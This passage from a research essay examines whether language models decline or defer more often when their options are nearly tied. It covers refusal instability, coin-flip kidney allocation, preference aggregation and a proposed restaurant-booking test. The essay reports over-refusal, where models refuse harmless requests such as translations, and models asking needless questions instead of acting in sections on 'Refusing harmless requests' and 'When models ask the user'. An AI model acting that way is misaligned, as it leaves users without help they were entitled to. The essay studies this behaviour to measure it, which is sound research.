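| 9 to 1 | 10% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 56% | 6% | 38% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 to 3 | 75% | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| 1 to 9 | 90% | 1% | 81% | 18% |

Under ordinary sampling, refusals become steadily more common as complying gets worse, with no peak at the tie.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often the outcome changes when the same request is repeated. He gave 876 harmful prompts from two standard test sets to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table gives the share of prompts whose five responses at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

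| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

These figures overstate the number of near ties. If a model refuses a prompt with probability $q$ and otherwise complies, five independent responses include both outcomes with probability $1-q^5-(1-q)^5$. This is 94% at an exact tie, but still 41% when the model refuses 90% of the time, and 5% when it refuses 99% of the time. Larsen's stricter measure is more informative. He calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of all 20 responses have the most common label. Between 7% and 12% of prompts were unstable, depending on the model.

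Responses at a temperature of 0 should never vary, yet Llama gave five identical responses to only 73% of the prompts and Qwen 2.5 to only 18%. The cause is probably tiny rounding differences in the graphics chips. Rounding can change which token ranks first only if two tokens are almost tied, so changes at temperature 0 begin with a near tie. But the tied tokens may be just two ways of starting a sentence, and the responses may diverge later.

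Some of the changes are labelling errors by the judge. For Qwen 2.5, 154 prompts each produced five identical responses, but the judge labelled those responses inconsistently for 9 of the prompts. Those 9 errors are among the model's 81 changes at temperature 0. If the judge made errors at the same rate on the other prompts, about 51 of the 81 changes would be labelling errors. For Llama, the judge gave inconsistent labels to identical responses on only 1 of 643 prompts, so the problem varies by model. When Larsen kept only the labels that a second judge agreed with, the share of prompts with any change over all 20 responses fell from 26.8% to 17.5% for the two models that both judges had labelled. That filter may also remove borderline responses.

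The partial answers in Larsen's data complicate the claim that there is no third outcome. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once across the 20 responses. This falls to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals, so more than half of the affected prompts switched only between refusals and partial answers. One request for copyrighted text produced 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers. Partial answers were the most common, as the power logit would predict for doing neither. But a partial answer gives the user some of what they asked for, which the outside option doesn't. A model trained to give partial answers to borderline requests would also behave this way, without any conflict between candidates.

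Outcomes varied most when it was unclear whether complying would do harm. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that the most common label covered an average of only 57% of responses to copyright requests, compared with 99% for self-harm requests (of which there were only 15). He also found that outcomes were less consistent for prompts that a model complied with more often, and concludes that models respond less consistently to borderline requests. This correlation is to be expected in part because the models refuse most of these prompts almost every time, so a prompt with some compliance will usually have a mixture of labels.

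A later study suggests that most refusals are well away from a tie between refusing and answering. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven models, including newer ones from the Gemma and Qwen families, on 2,650 prompts from three benchmarks. They took the prompts each model refused at temperature 0 and sampled new responses at temperature 2. On average, 91.9% of the new responses were still refusals. They did not count incoherent text as a refusal, so some of the other 8.1% may be neither refusals nor answers.

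Howard and colleagues also show that researchers can often tell from a model's internal activity whether it will refuse, after it has read the request but before it has written anything. This fits the idea that refusal depends more on how the model classifies the request than on a comparison of finished answers. But the model could still be comparing rough versions of its answers internally.

### Refusing harmless requests

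Over-refusal means refusing a request the model should have fulfilled. OpenAI's examples of models breaking its rules include many such refusals. For example, a model should not cite privacy when a user asks for a list of estate agents in a Texas town, or refuse to translate a question about whether cannabis is legal. Both requests share a topic or some wording with requests the model should refuse.

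A model might refuse a harmless request that sounds dangerous because of decision conflict, meaning that the reasons for and against answering are nearly balanced. The fixed-threshold explanation is that the model overestimates the harm. Both explanations predict more refusals for borderline requests than for plainly innocent ones, so a high rate of over-refusal does not favour either.

The conflict and threshold explanations lead to different predictions about plainly harmful requests. If closely balanced reasons for and against complying caused refusals, a model should refuse less once the case against complying became overwhelming. In Larsen's results, however, the four models refused between 79% and 93% of prompts chosen for being harmful, and their outcomes were more consistent when the prompt contained an obviously dangerous word such as "bomb". Conflict could still add some refusals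 on borderline requests to those that a threshold produces. To detect them, a researcher would need to check whether models refuse borderline requests more often than the steady rise in refusals with increasing harm would predict.

Howard and colleagues' prompts would be a reasonable starting point, because a model should refuse 1,300 of them and answer the other 1,350. Human raters could score each prompt for harm, and a researcher could then plot the refusal rate against the score. Partial answers would need a separate curve, since they are expected to be most common at intermediate harm scores.

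### When the most helpful answer is not the safest

The explanation applies best to a system that judges its candidate responses by two criteria and requires them to agree. Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller they can take alongside a prescription. Draft A gives an exact dose, which is helpful but risky because the system doesn't know the user's medical history. Draft B gives general information and recommends asking a pharmacist, which is safe but less helpful. One grader ranks the drafts by helpfulness and another by safety, and the system sends a draft only if both graders rank it first. Here the graders disagree, so the system declines. If the rankings were noisy, this would be the dual logit, which gave a 68% chance of deferral in the earlier example of a trade-off between two treatments.

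Such a system would behave like a person in conflict. It would send either draft if that were the only one, because both graders would have to rank it first, but it would decline to send either if it had both. A more ordinary design gives each criterion a minimum score. Suppose draft A scores 8 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, draft B scores 2 and 8, and draft C, a compromise, scores 6 on both.

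| Drafts available | Both graders must prefer the same draft | Both scores must be at least 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | sends A | declines |
| A and B | declines | declines |
| A, B and C | declines | sends C |

The two designs give the same result when only A and B are available. They differ when A is the only draft, and when the compromise, C, is added to A and B. If the system requires agreement, adding C doesn't change the result, because A is still the most helpful draft and B is still the safest. If it requires minimum scores, it can give C instead of refusing. OpenAI's preference for partial answers is closer to the design with minimum scores, because the model is supposed to look for a draft like C.

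OpenAI's rules are less clear about what a model should do when two principles are evenly balanced. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that its worked examples often use hard prompts near an important decision boundary. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October update is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI has also released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. Such tests can show where a model departs from the rules, but showing that balance itself causes refusals would require many versions of one conflict, with the strength of each side varied in small steps.

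The most convincing evidence that decision conflict causes refusals would be a pair of drafts that a model sends when it has either one alone but withholds when it has both. Refusals should then fall if one draft is improved until it is both more helpful and safer than the other. Control prompts should pair each draft with one that is worse on both criteria, because a longer prompt could change how often the model refuses. The researcher would also need many samples of each prompt, because Larsen's models often changed their response to an identical request.

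## Do language models defer more when options are close?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would offer a language model several acceptable options, let it choose none of them, and vary only how close they are in value. The existing experiments each do part of this. In some, models almost never declined to choose, while in others they declined most of the time.

### Two patients and a coin

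*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models the questions that McElfresh and colleagues had asked people about who should get a single available kidney. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. In one version a model had to pick one of two patients, and in another it could also flip a coin. People had flipped the coin 30% of the time, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped it most often, though still much less often than people.

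The researchers then replaced the coin with other ways of not choosing, such as "I need more information" and "Both patients are too similar". The models rarely chose the second, even though it fits a near tie.

This looks bad for the near-tie explanation, but the models had few near ties to begin with. When they had to pick a patient, they answered 14 questions 60 times each and nearly always picked the same one. If the less popular patient has a share of $q$ in the forced choice, the power logit with $p=2$ predicts deferral of $2q(1-q)$. Applying this to each question and averaging gives low figures for the models:

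| Who answered | Less popular patient's average share, forced choice | Deferral predicted with $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| People | 17.3% | at most 28.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The power logit therefore predicts a low rate of coin flips for these models. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the most divided forced choices of the models in the table, which fits its greater use of the coin.

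The pattern of coin flips is harder to explain. Dickerson and colleagues normally kept earlier questions and answers in the conversation. When they removed this history, Gemini 1.5 Pro flipped the coin every time on two of the questions in which the patients differed only in how much they drank. In the forced version, which included the history, it had picked the lighter drinker every time on all such questions. A power logit cannot predict unanimous deferral on a question where the forced choice is unanimous. The same model had split 48% to 52% between two 32-year-old non-drinkers with one and two dependants, where the coin should have been most attractive.

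People had also preferred to flip a coin when the patients differed by one drink a week. Both results suggest that choosing a coin flip can express a judgment that the difference shouldn't count, even when the comparison is easy.

Dickerson and colleagues also trained four small open models on 3,960 human answers. None of the models had flipped the coin before training. All four did afterwards, but mostly in different cases from people. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

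Random guessing gives a baseline for these error rates. If people flip the coin 30% of the time, the person will have picked a patient in 70% of the cases where a model flips at random. The trained models may have done slightly better than that. They also could not learn which people tend to be indecisive, because the prompts described the patients but not the person answering.

### Newer models that leave it to chance

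Newer models have replaced all nine that Dickerson and colleagues tested, and some of the newer ones behave very differently. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested how 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose which of two patients should get a transplant. Patient A had no harmful habits, while patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs but had since stopped. Both had the same prospects after a transplant. The models could choose either patient or decide randomly.

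The models decided randomly in 82.6% of trials. Among people, 67.6% chose patient A and only about 29% decided randomly. When the models answered each question in a separate conversation, they still decided randomly 64% of the time.

Hosseini and colleagues also varied the wording of the third option for five of the models:

| Third option | How often the models took it |
|---|---|
| Decide randomly | 79.3% |
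| Leave it to chance | 77.8% |
| Flip a coin | 73.5% |
| Decline to choose | 59.1% |

Declining to choose is the closest of these to an outside option because it leaves the kidney unassigned. The drop of about 20 points suggests that some models favored giving both patients an equal chance over opting out.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they chose randomly because they were applying a rule about fairness, and it shows little sign that they had difficulty comparing the patients. In 279 responses, a model rated patient B as highly responsible and still chose randomly. In 97% of these, it acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside for the sake of fairness. The random choices could also be treated as deferral at an exact tie, because nothing else separates the patients if a model ignores blame. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produced an answer, and for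 the two OpenAI models it was only an explanation written for the user.

The study also came close to testing the effect of the gap by varying whether patient B had known that the habit was dangerous or had no easy way to find out. Ignorance makes B less blameworthy, which narrows the difference between the patients. Models chose patient A in 24.2% of trials when B had known and in 7.5% when B could not easily have known, and most of that drop was matched by an increase in random allocation. The near-tie explanation predicts this shift, but so does a fairness rule, because the models also rated it as more unfair to penalize a patient who hadn't known.

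Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier kidney study to which attributes differ between the patients. In their account, models readily choose between patients who differ in age or dependants, which the models treat as legitimate reasons, but randomize when the patients differ only in blame. If so, the rate of deferral depends heavily on which differences a model treats as legitimate, and a researcher who measures closeness by adding up all the differences will misjudge which cases are near ties.

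### When models ask the user

A chatbot can also hand the decision back to the user. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus to recommend one of five options to two people who had each rated all five. In one case, the first person gave option C a 1 and option D a 4, and the second gave C a 9 and D a 4. C has the higher total (10 against 8), but D leaves the less satisfied person better off (4 against 1). Two reasonable rules for combining the ratings therefore lead to different recommendations.

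Du varied who had the authority to settle this. In some prompts Du did not specify who, in some Du told the model to decide, and in others Du told it to consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different choices. The table gives the share of responses that recommended a single option.

| Ratings | Who decides how to combine them | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
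| The two rules disagree | Not stated | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| The two rules disagree | The model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The two rules disagree | The users | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Favourites differ but the rules agree | The users | 1.0% | 65.3% | 20.3% |
| Both people have the same favourite | The users | 100% | 98.5% | 82.8% |

When the users kept the decision and the rules led to different options, nearly every response explained which option each rule led to and asked which rule to use. When both people had the same favourite, the models usually just recommended it. The models can therefore recognize a conflict and defer because of it, which the kidney studies do not show.

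However, they did so because the prompt instructed them to. Without that instruction, they recommended an option more than 93% of the time in the same conflicts. The conflict is also between two criteria, as in the dual logit, and Du did not vary how close the options were under either criterion.

Du's data allow a rough check of the power logit. With $p=2$, the predicted deferral rate equals the chance that two independent answers to the same question disagree. For 250 of the conflicting cases, Du repeated the same prompt, which didn't state who should decide, and counted how often the recommendation changed.

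| Model | Recommendation changed on repeating | Made no single recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 10.0% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 2.1% |

The two columns should be about equal, but Claude Sonnet 5 was the least stable of the three models and deferred least. The second column covers more cases than the first, so the comparison isn't exact. One could fit a separate exponent to each model, but Claude's would be close to 1, which means almost no hesitation. Claude often gave different answers to the same question without becoming more likely to defer.

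The latest models instead err by asking too much. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, built 4,320 tasks, such as choosing an apartment for a group or scheduling a meeting. Half lacked information the model needed. In the other half, the model could act immediately, sometimes because the missing information made no difference. For example, if one apartment is best regardless of how someone ranks two others, the model doesn't need to ask about that ranking.

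GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, made the wrong decision in 321 tasks, and in 303 of them it should have acted but didn't. It failed to act in about 14% of the tasks where it should have acted, and made the wrong decision in fewer than 1% of those that required a question or a change to the request. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were about 22% and 4%.

Some of this came from the format of the prompt. Astra made both decisions correctly in 77% of a set of matched pairs with the original instructions, and in 98% when the prompt spelled out what each type of answer had to contain. The options were the same in both cases, so their closeness can't explain the improvement.

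Li and colleagues treat a tie for best as a case in which the model should act, because any of the tied options will do. Their data could therefore be used to test the near-tie explanation with little extra work. If ties cause deferral, models should ask more needless questions when several options are equally good than when one is best. The comparison would have to control for task type and size, which also affect how often models make mistakes.

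Models also rarely defer when a person's preferences don't settle a question. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. Often the ranking didn't determine the answer, because one bundle had the best item and the other had more good ones. All four models almost always chose the bundle with the best item, even against a bundle of 20 others, and seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption. Offering "not enough information" as an answer made models more likely to respond that they couldn't tell, but on one type of question it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to respond that way when the answer was clear.

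### Longer lists and added options

The power logit predicts that adding an option to a menu raises deferral unless the new option is much better than the rest. Two recent studies added options, but neither let the models choose nothing. They are still useful because they measured how the options' scores changed.

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested open models from four families on questions with 5 to 160 options, only one of which was correct. As the list grew, accuracy fell and the gap in score between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer shrank, mostly because the correct answer's score dropped. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text did not have the same effect, so the length of the prompt was not the main cause.

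In that sense, longer lists do bring the top options closer together. The models had to answer, so they made more errors and increasingly picked options near the start of the list. With 160 options, splitting the list into small groups and comparing the winners raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on two of the tasks. A person overwhelmed by a long menu might choose nothing, but the study doesn't show whether these models would have done the same if allowed.

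Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested whether adding an option changes the odds between two existing ones, which Gerasimou's second axiom forbids, in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made almost 300,000 calls to the model. Jev sorted news stories and customer requests into categories, and they tracked the odds between the correct category and the strongest wrong one.

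Every type of added option changed those odds by more than Jev's ordinary variation between identical calls. In the two main sets of requests, the typical change was a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Even a plainly irrelevant category that received at most 0.1% of the probability changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2. With 255 options, most of them irrelevant, the factor was about 2.8.

The researchers also added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, as in the red bus/blue bus problem. The correct answer's average probability fell from 65.6% to 64.0%. Luce's rule predicts a fall to about 49%, because it treats the paraphrase as a distinct new option. Most of the paraphrase's probability instead came from the wrong answer it restated.

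Suppose a program draws two answers from such probabilities and abstains if they differ. With the average figures, it would abstain 45% of the time before the paraphrase is added and 52% after, compared with 63% under Luce's rule. Jev thus partly avoids the extra deferral that duplicates cause in the power logit. The remedy in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* removes the effect of a duplicate completely, but the proof covers only duplicates with identical internal representations, which different wordings seldom have.

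Rajput and colleagues made Jev's scores almost independent of which other options were offered by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option. But the highest-scoring option was then correct 8.7 percentage points less often. Comparing options side by side evidently helps the model, but it also makes each option's value depend on the others. Jev is a specialized classifier, so a chatbot choosing a restaurant may behave differently, but it would be rash to assume that it assigns each option a fixed stimulus intensity.

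### A preference for doing nothing

A model may also defer because it prefers inaction. Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful action as worse than an equally harmful failure to act. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found in 2025 that language models showed this bias more strongly than people did in moral dilemmas. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rephrasing the question could change their advice. *OMIT the Action* (2026) points out that the comparison of action and omission used only 13 pairs of scenarios and a few families of models.

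This bias toward inaction is easy to mistake for an effect of near ties, because it is clearest when the options are close. If a model slightly favors inaction, that preference doesn't change its choice when acting is much better or much worse than doing nothing, but it determines the choice when the two are almost equal. A researcher who studied only dilemmas would see more inaction in the balanced cases and might conclude that the balance had caused it.

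The two explanations make different predictions when doing nothing is separate from the options being compared. A bonus for inaction raises the value of the outside option by a constant amount, as in the fixed-threshold model. The language model should then sometimes decline a good option offered alone, and should be less likely to decline when a second good option is added. The power logit predicts that the language model will accept a good option offered alone and be more likely to decline when a second is added.

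Du's results also fit poorly with a general preference for inaction. When the models had not been told who should decide, they recommended an option more than 93% of the time, and those recommendations would not have harmed anyone. The bias toward inaction may be limited to dilemmas in which acting hurts someone. A test of near ties should therefore use harmless choices and vary the wording of the question so that "no" sometimes means choosing and sometimes means deferring.

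### The missing test

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a restaurant for tonight and gives it a short list. Several of the restaurants can be good, and a wrong choice does no serious harm. The assistant may book one or leave the choice to the user.

The researcher must first find out which restaurants are close for the particular model, which forced choices can show, since people's ratings may not match its preferences. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) has suitable material for products. Its 44,000 problems keep prices fixed and vary the quality of one option in small steps, with the options shown in both orders. All of the problems force a choice, so a researcher would only need to add an option not to choose. To create an exact tie, the researcher can change one option gradually until the model is equally likely to pick either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*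 (2026) locates this point where the log odds between the two options cross zero.

The order in which options are listed can make them look tied when they aren't. If a model always books the first restaurant on the list, averaging over both orders gives a 50–50 split, even though the model chose the same restaurant every time within each order. The power logit would predict 50% deferral from the average and none from the separate orders. This is a realistic danger, since Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient on about a third of the kidney questions when Dickerson and colleagues swapped the descriptions. Researchers should test every order and analyse each one separately.

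With three restaurants there are seven menus: each restaurant alone, three pairs and all three together. These can appear in 15 different orders. The researcher would then vary three things:

- **The gap.** Forced choices should split about 50–50, 60–40 and 90–10. With $p=2$ the power logit predicts deferral of 50%, 48% and 18%, so comparing only the first two would reveal very little.
- **The overall value.** All the restaurants should be merely decent in one version and excellent in another, with the same split in forced choices.
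- **The cost of deferring.** In one version the user is free to answer, and in another the user is in a meeting and the tables are going fast.

In half of the prompts, the user should add that they know all the restaurants and like them equally, which rules out the possibility that the model is asking to get information.

The wording of the way out should stay the same across menus, because it has a large effect on its own. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) gives a simple pattern from consumer research, in which a model picks one of two brands of diapers or neither. That paper also reads the probabilities of the answers directly from the model, which needs far fewer calls than counting sampled choices. But this works only for short answers, and a user normally gets a full reply. A full reply can do at least four things, which researchers should count separately:

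| Response | Example | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses | Books the Thai place | Choice |
| Asks | "Thai or Greek?" | Deferral |
| Lists without choosing | Describes both and stops | Deferral, reported separately |
| Declines | "I can't make bookings" | Neither, if the cause is a rule or a missing tool |

Du used another language model to classify replies of this type without telling it which condition each reply came from. Its labels matched human labels at least 98.5% of the time on the main questions. Models should be asked separately why they deferred. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "Equal" or "Depends" to a moral dilemma, which helps separate indifference from uncertainty about the circumstances. Flanigan and Si found in simulations that letting people report indecision can greatly speed up the learning of their preferences, even if the report doesn't distinguish conflict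 from indifference. Testing the power logit requires that distinction, because a model that reports indifference and still defers is wasting the user's time.

### A worked prediction

Suppose the three restaurants have stimulus intensities of 6, 4 and 10, and that $p=2$. With only the first two on the list, the model books them 36% and 16% of the time and defers the other 48%. With all three, the logit shares are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so it books them 9%, 4% and 25% of the time and defers 62%. The square roots of the booking probabilities add up to one for all three restaurants, as they do for the pair:

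$$\sqrt{0.09}+\sqrt{0.04}+\sqrt{0.25}=0.3+0.2+0.5=1$$

A fixed-threshold model can match the first pair exactly, with values of 36 and 16 for the restaurants and 48 for the outside option. Giving the third restaurant a value of 100 keeps the same odds between restaurants as in the power logit. The two models then make very different predictions for every other menu:

| Restaurants on the list | Deferral, power logit | Deferral, fixed threshold |
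|---|---|---|
| 6 alone | 0% | 57% |
| 4 alone | 0% | 75% |
| 10 alone | 0% | 32% |
| 6 and 4 | 48% | 48% |
| 6 and 10 | 47% | 26% |
| 4 and 10 | 41% | 29% |
| 6, 4 and 10 | 62% | 24% |

Under the fixed threshold, the model books the three restaurants 18%, 8% and 50% of the time when all are on the list. The square roots of these rates add up to 1.41.

A moderate number of responses would be enough to tell 1.41 from 1. If $k$ options are on the menu, the researcher collects $n$ independent responses and the true roots add up to one, the standard error of the estimated sum is approximately

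$$\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{4n}}$$

With three options and 400 responses, this is about 0.035. The full design has 12 combinations of gap, value and cost, each shown in 15 orders. That makes 180 prompts, or 72,000 responses for one set of restaurants, about a quarter of the calls that Rajput and colleagues made. Several sets would be better, because a result from one set might depend on its particular descriptions.

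In practice $p$ is unknown, so the researcher would estimate it from the pairs and check whether the same exponent makes the roots add up to one for all three restaurants together. The forced choices provide another check, since a forced split of 60–40 should become 69–31 among the responses that name an option when deferral is allowed.

### Results that would refute the power logit

| Result | Why it conflicts with the power logit | What might explain it |
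|---|---|---|
| The model often declines a lone, acceptable option | A lone option has a logit share of 1 | A threshold, or a preference for inaction |
| Deferral is no higher at a 50–50 split than at 90–10 | With two options, deferral peaks at a tie | A learned habit of asking, or of never asking |
| The model often defers between options when its forced choices are unanimous | A share near 1 leaves almost nothing for deferral | A rule that the difference shouldn't count |
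| Pairs and triples need different exponents | One exponent must fit every menu | A threshold, or another formula for conflict |
| A third option changes the odds between the other two | Those odds must stay constant | Similarity between options, or their position in the list |
| Better options reduce deferral although the forced split is the same | Only the ratios between intensities matter | A threshold, or the reciprocal-differences model |

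A few refusals of a restaurant offered alone would not matter much, since models sometimes misread a prompt. The researcher should decide in advance how many to tolerate, and measure the rate of such stray refusals using options nobody could object to.

Varying the cost of deferring is a less decisive test. The power logit has no term for this cost, so raising it could reduce deferral only by lowering $p$. If the roots add up to one at each cost but with a different $p$, the formula still describes the choices, but $p$ is not a fixed trait of the model. If deferral at a tie disappears as soon as deferring has a small cost, this deferral makes little practical difference to users.

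The prediction of constant odds will probably fail first, since adding an option easily changed the odds in Jev. Root additivity could still hold, because the sum of the roots depends only on the choice probabilities within one menu. Researchers should therefore report the two tests separately. If the odds shift but one exponent still works for every menu, the model defers as the power logit predicts, with stimulus intensities that change with the menu. If different menus require different exponents but deferral still peaks at ties, closeness affects deferral, but the power logit doesn't describe the effect correctly.
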